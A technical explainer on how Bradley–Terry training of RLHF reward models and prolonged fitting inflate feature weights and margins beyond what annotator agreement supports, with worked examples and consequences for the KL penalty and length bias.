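# Overconfident reward models: how Bradley–Terry training and repeated epochs exaggerate feature weights

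## What a reward model's scores say about human agreement

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because a good answer is often easy to recognise but hard to specify. They cannot hire enough people to grade every response a language model produces during training, so they collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

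In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They showed labelers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same steps to the wide mix of requests that people send to a general assistant.

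During training, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's output drifts from the original model's. Because the score and the penalty are in the same units, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. If a reward model adds two points for a list when the human judgments support half a point, a list offsets the penalty for four times as much drift as it should.

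The human judgments contain little information. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers converse with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and, for the helpfulness data, picked the more helpful one. Workers could also record the strength of their preference, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as wins and losses of equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to one prompt, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

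Usually only one person judges each pair. When several people judge the same pair, the standard practice is to keep only the majority vote, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined four preference datasets to see how annotators differ, but could use only two, because one of the others had a single participant per conversation and the other gave aggregated scores without recording who gave them. A typical training set therefore shows which response won each comparison but almost nothing about label uncertainty, meaning how much people would disagree if many labelled the same pair.

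### From scores to agreement rates

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, and it remains the most common basis for reward models in the account of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

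$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference $s_A - s_B$ is the margin, and under this model it equals the log-odds that people prefer A. Only the margin matters. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it. (Ouyang and colleagues fix the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations average 0.)

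Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$$

A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69 whichever response won. A margin of 0.85 gives a loss of 0.36 if the higher-scoring response won and 1.20 if it lost. At a margin of 4.6, the two losses are 0.01 and 4.61. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences, with a large neural network supplying the scores. An epoch is one full pass over the comparison data.

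The loss above assumes a hard label, which records the winner as 1 and the loser as 0. A soft label records a probability in between. If six out of ten people choose A, a dataset can record their choices as ten hard labels or one soft label of 0.6. Either way, a reward model that can fit any margin for that pair will learn a margin of 0.41. With only one hard label, no finite margin brings the loss to zero.

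The formula converts a margin into the share of people who should choose the higher-scoring response. The right-hand column of the table gives the chance that two people, judging independently, choose the same response. This chance is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ when a share $p$ favours one response.

| Margin | People who choose the higher-scoring response | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
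| 0.41 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 58% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 82% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 98% |

The percentage of people who prefer a response is easy to confuse with the percentage of the time two annotators agree, and published agreement figures are nearly always the latter. A 68% agreement rate between two annotators is consistent with a population that splits 80 to 20.

### How often annotators agree

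Judging by these figures, margins of 4.6 should be rare. Some of the figures come from the projects above, and two are more recent. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes a study in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons after three days.

| Year | Source | Whose choices | Agreement |
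|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Hired labelers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who made the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group of labelers, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
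| 2026 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Annotators with each other, on persuasiveness | 56.0% |
| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days apart | 68.0% |

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, so an average agreement rate doesn't determine the right margin for each pair. If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement between two annotators would mean that about 84% of people prefer the same response, a margin of roughly 1.6. Agreement of 56% would mean about 67% and a margin of 0.7. But if half the pairs were obvious to everybody and half were coin tosses, two annotators would agree 75% of the time, and the right margins would be very large for the obvious half and zero for the rest. A reward model has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of pair, mostly from one label per pair.

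People are also inconsistent with themselves, though the evidence is limited to 75 comparisons from ten people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had first called it slightly better.

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion rather than error. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They found such differences on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after setting aside pairs where everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. In a sample of the disputed pairs, verbosity was a cause of disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32%. So people differ in their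 tastes for length and layout, which are also features a model can easily detect in a response.

Labels also depend on who gives them. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. Jha looked at the pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, and on 9.2% of these easy cases the experts and crowdworkers had picked opposite winners. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs. That figure looks worse than those in the table partly because annotators could also choose a tie.

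The Bradley–Terry model uses one probability to represent the combined effects of fatigue, unclear instructions, and differences in expertise and values. Each of these pulls the choice rate towards 50%, and a given shift in that rate shrinks the margin between scores by the same amount whatever the cause.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the rates at which people choose. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines this for rankings of any length. For pairs, it means that A wins 70% of the comparisons in which the model gives A a 70% chance of winning. The model is overconfident if its predictions are more extreme than people's choices, for example if A wins only 60% of those comparisons. The model's margin is then 0.85, while a margin of 0.41 would match the labels.

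Reward models are not always overconfident. Bai and colleagues, who typically trained for a single epoch, plotted their models' accuracy against the margin and compared it with the Bradley–Terry curve. The models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on majority votes from MultiPref and tested it on pairs it had not seen. On pairs where the annotators agreed, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 66%. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger public model, the averages were 84% and 76%. These results suggest overconfidence but don't prove it, because the test picks out the ties after people have voted.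 Even a calibrated model will sometimes predict 70% for a pair that turns out to divide people evenly.

Calibration is also measured as an average, so a model can be well calibrated over the whole test set even if it overweights lists and underweights clear explanations. For the same reason, temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant, can correct the average without changing the weight of lists relative to other features.

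### The weight of a single feature

The feature weight is the change in score that goes with a feature when the other features stay fixed. Suppose people compare pairs of responses that are equal in every respect except that one of them uses a list, and the list wins 60% of the time. The weight that these labels support is the margin that predicts 60%:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

A list is then a partly predictive feature, because the response with a list wins in six cases out of ten.

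The condition "equal in every respect" matters because a raw win rate does not determine the weight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that responses that agree with the user can win nearly all their comparisons and still have a lower average score than those that don't. This can happen when their losses are rare but large. Suppose nine in ten list responses score 1 point above the plain alternative, and one in ten, where the list has mangled the answer, scores 20 points below. Lists win about 66% of comparisons, yet their average score is 1.1 points lower.

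A fitted weight is too large if it exceeds the population weight, which is the weight the feature would get from the same model fitted to unlimited labels from the same source. The population weight is a definite target because maximum likelihood estimates approach a fixed value as data accumulate. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates the standard result that, if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and the mix of comparisons stays the same, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows without limit.

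The inflation factor is the fitted weight divided by the population weight. In the list example, a fitted weight of 0.81 gives a factor of 2, and the model predicts that lists win 69% of otherwise equal comparisons when they actually win 60%. With a factor of about 5.4, it would predict 90%. The factor is misleading for features whose population weight is close to zero, because an error of very few percentage points can make it very large.

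### Taste, data and fitting

Someone who complains that a reward model "likes lists too much" may mean that people favour lists more than they should, that the training data make lists look more popular than they are, or that fitting has exaggerated the preference for lists in the data. Only the third is inflation, because the population weight already includes people's tastes and the quirks of the dataset, and unlimited labels from the same source would reproduce both.

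Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come close to separating the three. They studied four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response had a list, it was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. To measure people's own preferences, they had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature while leaving the rest roughly unchanged, then asked people to choose between the versions. The reward models scored the list version higher about as often as people chose it. For jargon and vagueness, the version the models scored higher differed from the one most people chose in more than half the pairs.

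Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar gap involving length. When a labeler's edit both improved and shortened a summary, people chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Either gap could come from the data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) assumes that surface cues predict the chosen response in the Skywork data, so its remedy is to reweight the training pairs. A model fitted perfectly to unlimited data of that kind would still use those cues.

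Another weakness of counting which response scores higher is that a calibrated weight and an inflated one can give the same count. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reward model has a weight of 0.405 for lists and scores pairs of responses that differ only in whether they use a list. It will score the list higher every time, even though only 60% of people choose it. This is correct, because the model's predicted probability is 60% each time. With a weight of 4.05, it would also score the list higher every time, but its predicted probability would be 98%. Only the size of the margin distinguishes the two cases.

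## Why closer fitting pushes margins past the evidence

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, increasing the winner's margin in a comparison always lowers that comparison's loss, however large the margin already is. If other labels conflict with that result, the total loss is lowest at a finite margin. Many comparisons in a preference dataset have no conflicting labels, so their margins depend on how long training runs rather than on how many people agree.

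### The push from a single label

Write $m$ for the winner's margin over the loser and $p = \sigma(m)$ for the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler made. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\left[-\log \sigma(m)\right] = -(1 - p)$$

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a hard label pushes the margin $m$ up with strength $1 - p$, where $p = \sigma(m)$. The push is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.10 at 2.2, and 0.01 at 4.6. It shrinks fast but never reaches zero, because $\sigma(m)$ is below 1 for every finite $m$.

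When several people judge the same pair, their pushes add up. If six out of ten choose A, six labels push A's margin up by $1 - p$ each and four push it down by $p$ each:

$$6(1 - p) - 4p = 6 - 10p$$

This is zero at $p = 0.6$, which gives the margin of 0.41. The margin stops there only because four people disagreed. Without them, the total push would be $6(1-p)$, which is positive at every margin, so the best margin would be infinite. A single label on a pair also pushes the margin toward infinity, but more weakly than six unanimous labels.

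The balance can also be stated in terms of wins. Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that, at the best fit, each competitor's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A response that won its only comparison has one actual win, but its expected number is $p$, which is less than 1 at any finite margin.

### When a finite best fit exists

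Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 proved exactly when the Bradley–Terry scores that maximise the likelihood are finite. In Butler and Whelan's version of Ford's condition, the scores are all finite if and only if there is no way to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game against the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, equivalently require a chain of wins from every option to every other.

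Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. The wins form a cycle, so the best fit is finite, with three equal scores. If A had beaten C instead, A would be undefeated, so no finite scores would fit best.

Bong and Rinaldo also prove that a finite fit very likely exists when the comparisons link the options densely enough and few of them are lopsided. They measure this by weighting each pair by its number of comparisons times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one option beats the other. For the same number of comparisons, a pair that people split 99 to 1 therefore counts about a twenty-fourth as much as a pair they split 60 to 40. If the measure is high enough, the chance that no finite fit exists is at most $2/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ options, or 2% for 10,000 options. This is encouraging for settings like online games, where thousands of players meet many opponents.

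Preference data for reward models, by contrast, typically contain a single comparison per prompt, according to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026). Each prompt is like a league of two teams that play one game, so Ford's condition always fails.

Rankings don't give a finite fit either. When one labeler ranks nine responses without ties, the ranking yields 36 comparisons, but the higher-ranked response wins every one. Only contradictory judgments, from another person or from the same person on another day, could supply the losses required for a finite fit.

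All this assumes that each response has a free score of its own. A reward model computes scores from the text, so labels on one prompt also constrain the scores on others. The condition that matters is then the one that Albert and Anderson worked out for logistic regression in 1984, which Butler and Whelan apply to paired comparisons. Take a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Any choice of weights gives each winner in the training data a margin, and there are three possibilities:

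| Case | What some choice of weights can do | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | Give every winner a positive margin | Infinite, with every predicted probability at 1 |
| Quasi-complete separation | Give some winners a positive margin, the others a margin of exactly zero, and none a negative one | Infinite for some comparisons, finite for others |
| Overlap | Neither of these | Finite |

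In both infinite cases, some set of weights gives every winner a margin of zero or more. Adding a positive multiple of those weights therefore lowers the loss on some comparisons and raises it on none.

### Three options, one of them rarely compared

Zhu and colleagues show how severe this problem can be in an example with three options. The options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, so people prefer option 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between options 1 and 2 but only one between options 1 and 3.

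Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and the first fitted gap typically lands within 0.07 or so of the true value. The single comparison determines only the sign of the gap between options 1 and 3. The fitted gap is plus infinity if option 1 wins, which has probability 0.73, and minus infinity if option 3 wins. If option 3 wins, a language model trained to maximise these scores would always produce it, although people like it less than option 1.

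The model can predict new comparisons badly even when the gap has the right sign. If training stops at a gap of 4.6 in favour of option 1, the expected loss on new comparisons between options 1 and 3 is about 1.25, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. If the gap has the wrong sign, the loss is about 3.4. In both cases, the loss keeps rising as the gap widens.

Zhu and colleagues generalise the example in their Theorem 2.2. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted scores on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In their problem, each comparison is between options 1 and 3 with probability $1/n$, and otherwise between options 1 and 2. The dataset therefore contains, on average, one comparison of options 1 and 3. The chance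 that it contains exactly one is at least 0.36, and the chance that option 3 wins that comparison is at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09.

That bound is conservative because it leaves out other datasets that give an infinite fitted gap. The gap is also infinite when option 1 wins the rare pair's only comparison, or when the rare pair appears several times with the same winner. Including these datasets brings the chance of an infinite gap to about 51%. In another 37% of datasets, the rare pair never appears, so option 3 could have any score.

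Theorem 2.2 is consistent with the standard convergence result, which fixes the mix of comparisons and lets $n$ grow. The theorem instead fixes $n$ first, then uses a mix in which one pair is rare enough to create a substantial chance of an infinite gap. If that pair's share stays at 1 in 500 while the dataset grows from 500 comparisons to 5,000, the chance of an infinite gap drops from 51% to about 7%, and it is negligible at 50,000.

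How a dataset grows determines which result is the better guide. If developers kept collecting labels on the same pairs, convergence would solve the problem. In practice they mostly add new prompts with new responses and one label each, so every pair stays rare. Zhu and colleagues say that their construction represents this situation, where the number of labels is comparable to the number of quantities to estimate. They add that with more options, the chance of an arbitrarily large loss rises from a small constant to nearly 1.

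Still, the theorem is about a worst case. It gives each option its own score, with no limit on the score's size and nothing learned from similar options, and it assumes that training runs all the way to the best fit. None of this is true of a neural network that a developer trains for an epoch or two. Zhu and colleagues call the mismatch between the loss and rarely compared pairs the root cause of overfitting in reward models, but they also concede that bias in the preference data may contribute. (Their remedy moves the labels towards the model's own predictions between epochs.)

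### Two features that people like equally

Closer fitting exaggerates feature weights in the same way. Suppose a reward model has only two weights, one for feature A and one for feature B. The two responses in each training comparison are identical except that one has a feature the other lacks, either A or B. The response with A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, and the response with B wins all 3 of its comparisons. People in general prefer the response with the feature 60% of the time in both cases, so both features have a population weight of 0.405.

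B's record is not unusual. A feature that wins 60% of the time and appears in three comparisons will win all three with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$. In a dataset with a thousand such features, about 216 would have perfect records.

A full fit gives A a weight of 0.405, which is exactly right, and gives B a weight of infinity. This is quasi-complete separation, because a positive weight on B alone gives all of B's winners a positive margin and leaves A's comparisons at zero. One loss would have kept B's weight finite. With three wins and one loss, it would be 1.10, which is still too large.

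In fact, no record of three comparisons leads to the right weight:

| B's record | Chance | Fully fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wins | 21.6% | $+\infty$ |
| 2 wins | 43.2% | 0.69 |
| 1 win | 28.8% | −0.69 |
| 0 wins | 6.4% | $-\infty$ |

Every weight in the table is larger in magnitude than 0.405, because three labels can't split as evenly as 60–40. About a third of the time, the weight also has the wrong sign.

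Nobody trains forever, so the practical question is how fast B's weight grows. Suppose it starts at zero and training takes very small steps on the summed loss, an idealisation known as gradient flow. The three labels push the weight $w$ up at a rate of

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 3\left(1 - \sigma(w)\right) = \frac{3}{1 + e^{w}}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^w$ and integrating from $w = 0$ gives

$$w + e^{w} = 3t + 1$$

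Here $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. If each step uses every comparison and the learning rate is 0.01, $t = 1$ corresponds to 100 epochs.

| $t$ | B's weight | Predicted win rate | Inflation factor | Training loss per comparison | Expected loss on a new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 75% | 2.6 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
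| 10 | 3.32 | 97% | 8.2 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 5.69 | 99.7% | 14 | 0.003 | 2.28 |

B's weight passes through the right value at about $t = 0.3$, but its three labels provide no way to detect this. The push at that point is 1.2, only slightly below the initial 1.5, and the training loss keeps falling smoothly. By $t = 1$, the model predicts new comparisons involving B slightly worse than it would if it ignored B. A's weight comes within 1% of 0.405 by $t = 0.2$ and stays there no matter how long training continues, because A's 40 losses keep the weight from growing further.

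### Why the weights grow with the logarithm of training time

B's weight rises by roughly 2.3 each time $t$ grows tenfold. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this pattern is general for linear models trained by gradient descent on completely separated data. Data is completely separated when some set of weights classifies it perfectly.

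Their argument begins with the fact that no finite weights can bring training to a halt. Along the direction of the separating weights, every example pushes the same way, so the pushes cannot cancel. The weights must therefore grow without limit. After $t$ steps they are

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The fixed vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in the direction that makes the smallest margin in the training data as large as possible for weights of a given length. The training loss, by contrast, falls in proportion to $1/t$. A run that cuts the loss by a factor of ten adds only a constant amount to the margins, so a loss curve that looks flat is compatible with margins that are still growing.

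Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Between epoch 50 and the end, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the classifier had become far more confident when it was wrong.

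They conclude that the rising held-out loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and advise developers to use the error rate instead to decide when to stop training. This is reasonable for an image classifier if the user only needs the most likely label, but it is poor advice for a reward model, because the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

If training continues on separable data, a reward model's held-out loss is also almost certain to rise eventually. Soudry and colleagues prove that this loss grows at least as fast as $\log t$ if the limiting weights misclassify even one held-out example. When people disagree about a pair, the model will contradict someone's label whichever response it scores higher.

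The direction of growth in their theorem depends on the optimiser. In one of their experiments, Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, converged to a different direction from gradient descent. For deep networks, they prove the theorem only in special cases, such as training one layer while the rest stay fixed. But the margins must keep growing in any network that drives its training loss towards zero, with any optimiser, because the loss on a hard label approaches zero only as its margin approaches infinity.

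### Networks that can fit every label

Feature A got the right weight because its 40 losses counteracted its 60 wins. This works only if the model can't distinguish the 40 comparisons from the 60. The two-weight model can't, so it has to give all 100 the same margin. A neural network takes the whole prompt and both responses as input, so it can identify individual comparisons by topic, an odd phrase or a spelling mistake. It can then learn a positive margin for the list in the 60 comparisons where the list won and a negative margin in the 40 where it lost.

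At the extreme, the network fits each of feature A's hundred comparisons separately, so each has a single label, as in B's case. Under gradient flow, the margin $w$ from one label solves $w + e^w = t + 1$, which gives 4.6 at $t = 100$. The model would then predict that 99% of people agree with the label on every pair, for the list on 60 pairs and against it on 40, when it should predict 60% in favour of the list on every pair.

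The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) considers linear models on separable data with more features than training examples, where infinitely many directions in weight space classify every training example correctly. Data can become separable with far fewer features than that. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (2018), Candès and Sur analyse logistic regression with normally distributed features in very large datasets and find a sharp threshold in the ratio of features to observations. A finite best fit almost certainly exists below this threshold and almost certainly doesn't above it.

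The formula in a companion work, *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018), puts the threshold at one feature for every two observations when the features are unrelated to the outcome. The threshold is lower when the features predict the outcome, because the data are then easier to separate.

These results suggest that whether a finite fit exists depends on how much of the network a developer trains. A single linear layer on top of a frozen language model might have 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons to learn from, a ratio of 0.04. A finite fit then probably exists, unless those features predict the labels almost perfectly. If the developer trains the whole network, as is usual, there are far more adjustable parameters than comparisons. The threshold is a rough guide at best, though, because a language model's features aren't normally distributed.

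A network that could fit every label won't necessarily do so. In a single epoch, it sees each comparison only once. This is consistent with the good calibration Bai and colleagues found in their helpfulness models. Hong and colleagues nonetheless describe predicted probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, though they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it.

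A single label supports only a small margin. If a uniform prior, which treats every agreement rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, is given full weight, the best prediction of the agreement rate after one label is 67%. The corresponding margin is 0.69, whereas maximum likelihood gives an infinite one.

### Preferences close to certainty

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reach a similar diagnosis by asking what large margins do to the language model. Suppose everybody prefers response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this only with an infinite margin. In the standard setup, the language model that best trades reward against drift satisfies

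$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model writes a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. With an infinite margin, the trained model never writes B, whatever the value of $\tau$. The penalty has no effect at all.

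Larger finite margins weaken the penalty more. With $\tau = 1$, a margin of 0.405 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 1.5. A margin equal to feature B's weight multiplies them by 28 at $t = 10$ and by 295 at $t = 100$.

Closer fitting pushes margins past the evidence because margins are measured in log-odds, where a small change in agreement near 100% moves them as much as a large change near 50%. Raising agreement from 50% to 60% adds 0.405 to the margin, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. No realistic number of labels per pair could distinguish 99% from 99.33%.

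Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the fitted margin can become infinite even when people disagree, because a few labels can make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all be for A about half the time, and the best fit to those labels predicts that nobody prefers B. That prediction is overconfident. When people really are unanimous, an infinite margin is an accurate prediction, and the objection is to using log-odds as a reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raise both objections and propose a squared loss that keeps the target margin finite.

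Their argument assumes that both stages of training reach their exact optimum, and they doubt that this happens with reward models. They think reward models end up underfit in practice, because developers regularise them and the scores never get near the infinite values that would fit the labels exactly. They therefore direct the criticism mainly at direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, and so loses the accidental protection of underfitting.

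A reward model can underfit its training labels and still be more confident than people's choices justify, so this need not conflict with Zhu and colleagues' claim that reward models overfit. At $t = 1$ in the two-feature example, B's weight is 1.07. The weight that best fits B's three labels is infinite, but 1.07 is already 2.6 times the weight that people's choices support.

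## How oversized margins become oversized feature weights

A reward model that fits its labels too closely can inflate all its feature weights by the same factor, which doesn't change how it ranks responses. It can also inflate some weights more than others, and then a different response may rank highest.

Suppose people's choices support a weight of 1.0 for a clear explanation and 0.405 for a list. One response has only the clear explanation and another has only the list. The clear response should lead by 0.595, so 64% of people would choose it. If fitting triples both weights, the lead grows to 1.785 and the predicted share to 86%. That prediction is overconfident, but the right response still scores higher. If fitting triples only the weight of the list, the list response wrongly leads by 0.215.

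Features A and B from the earlier two-feature example show relative distortion. Both have a population weight of 0.405, so people should split evenly between a response with A and one with B. After training to $t = 1$, A's weight is still 0.405 but B's is 1.07, and the model predicts that 66% of people will choose the response with B, rising to 95% by $t = 10$.

Temperature scaling removes uniform inflation. It can't correct the weights of both A and B, because dividing every score by 2.6 corrects B's weight but shrinks A's to about 0.15. Real fits usually contain both uniform and uneven inflation, so it helps to know which one a given use of the reward model is sensitive to.

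### When the size of the scores matters

Uniform inflation does no harm if a developer only needs to rank responses. It doesn't change the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs or which of sixteen candidate responses scores highest. It matters when the scores are weighed against another quantity in the same units.

In reinforcement learning, that something is usually the penalty for drifting from the original language model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, multiplied by a strength $b$ (the $\tau$ of the earlier formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift). By that formula, if two groups of responses score equally apart from one feature of weight $w$, training multiplies the odds of the group that has it by

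$$\exp(w/b)$$

The table applies this to a list at its correct weight of 0.405 and at 0.608, after fitting has inflated the weight by a factor of 1.5. The percentages assume that the original model used a list in 10% of its responses.

| Penalty strength $b$ | Odds multiplier, correct weight | Share of responses with a list | Odds multiplier, inflated weight | Share of responses with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
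| 1 | 1.5 | 14% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.12 | 29 | 77% | 159 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% | 438 | 98% |
| 0.04 | 25,000 | over 99.9% | 4 million | over 99.9% |

Even the correct weight greatly amplifies people's preferences when the penalty is low. People prefer the list by 1.5 to 1, but at $b = 0.1$ the optimal language model's odds of producing it are 58 times their starting value. Inflating the weight by a factor $c$ raises this multiplier to the power $c$, so $c = 1.5$ increases it from 58 to 438.

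This damage is easy to undo. Only the ratio $w/b$ matters, so a penalty of 0.15 brings the inflated list back to a multiplier of 58. A developer who tries several values of $b$ and keeps the one with the best outputs will cancel uniform inflation without knowing about it. Rescaling the rewards also works. If fitting has multiplied every score by $c$, it has also multiplied their standard deviation by $c$, so dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes $c$ exactly. However, the rescaled scores have a standard deviation of 1 whether people agreed 60% or 90% of the time, so their size no longer indicates how often people agreed.

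In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried both corrections while studying why reinforcement learning makes responses longer. In one test, they tripled the penalty strength from their standard 0.04 to 0.12. In another, they subtracted a running mean from the scores and divided by a running standard deviation. On WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to open questions, the language model's answers averaged 100 tokens before reinforcement learning and 230 after the standard run, compared with 120 with the tripled penalty and 128 with rescaled scores. On StackExchange, where answers already averaged 203 tokens before reinforcement learning, the corrections made hardly any difference (257 tokens after the standard run, 250 and 249 with the corrections).

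They also measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. In the standard WebGPT run, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the gain, and moving to longer bands accounted for the rest. With the tripled penalty, the figure was 15%. So the language model drifted much less, but most of its drift was still towards length. This is what the algebra predicts, since at the optimum a tripled penalty has the same effect as dividing every feature weight by three, and that leaves their proportions alone. (None of these runs need have reached the optimum, and the multipliers in the table are for models that do.)

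Retuning $b$ works only if the inflation is uniform across prompts as well as features. If a reward model's scores are twice too large on coding questions and correct on medical ones, the language model faces half the intended penalty on coding questions. No single value of $b$ gives the intended penalty on both, and neither does dividing the scores by a standard deviation taken over a mixed batch.

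A developer who adds two reward models together has a similar problem. Suppose one scores helpfulness, the other scores harmlessness, and fitting has doubled every weight in the helpfulness model. Each model still ranks responses correctly on the quality it scores, but helpfulness counts twice as much as it should in the sum.

### Many features and few labels

When one weight is estimated from enough comparisons, it is almost never inflated systematically. For a list that wins 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the average fitted weight from 100 comparisons is only about 1% too large. Scatter is a bigger problem, since the standard error is 0.20, half the weight. But a reward model estimates thousands of weights together from the same labels, and this does inflate them systematically.

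Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès located the threshold beyond which logistic regression has no finite best fit. Their paper *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* shows that, even before that threshold, maximum likelihood exaggerates the weights when there are many features. This happens even with five or ten observations per feature, which statistics courses teach is enough for nearly unbiased weights. In the paper's main simulation, which has 4,000 observations and 800 features, or five observations per feature, the fitted weights cluster around 1.499 times the true ones. With ten observations per feature, the factor is 1.168.

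The weights are inflated because the features can fit chance patterns in the labels. Each of the 800 features can fit a few, and together they make the outcomes look more predictable than they are, so larger weights fit the training data better. The inflation factor grows without limit as the number of features approaches the threshold for separation, beyond which the weights are infinite. Confirming that a finite fit exists therefore does not rule out inflation.

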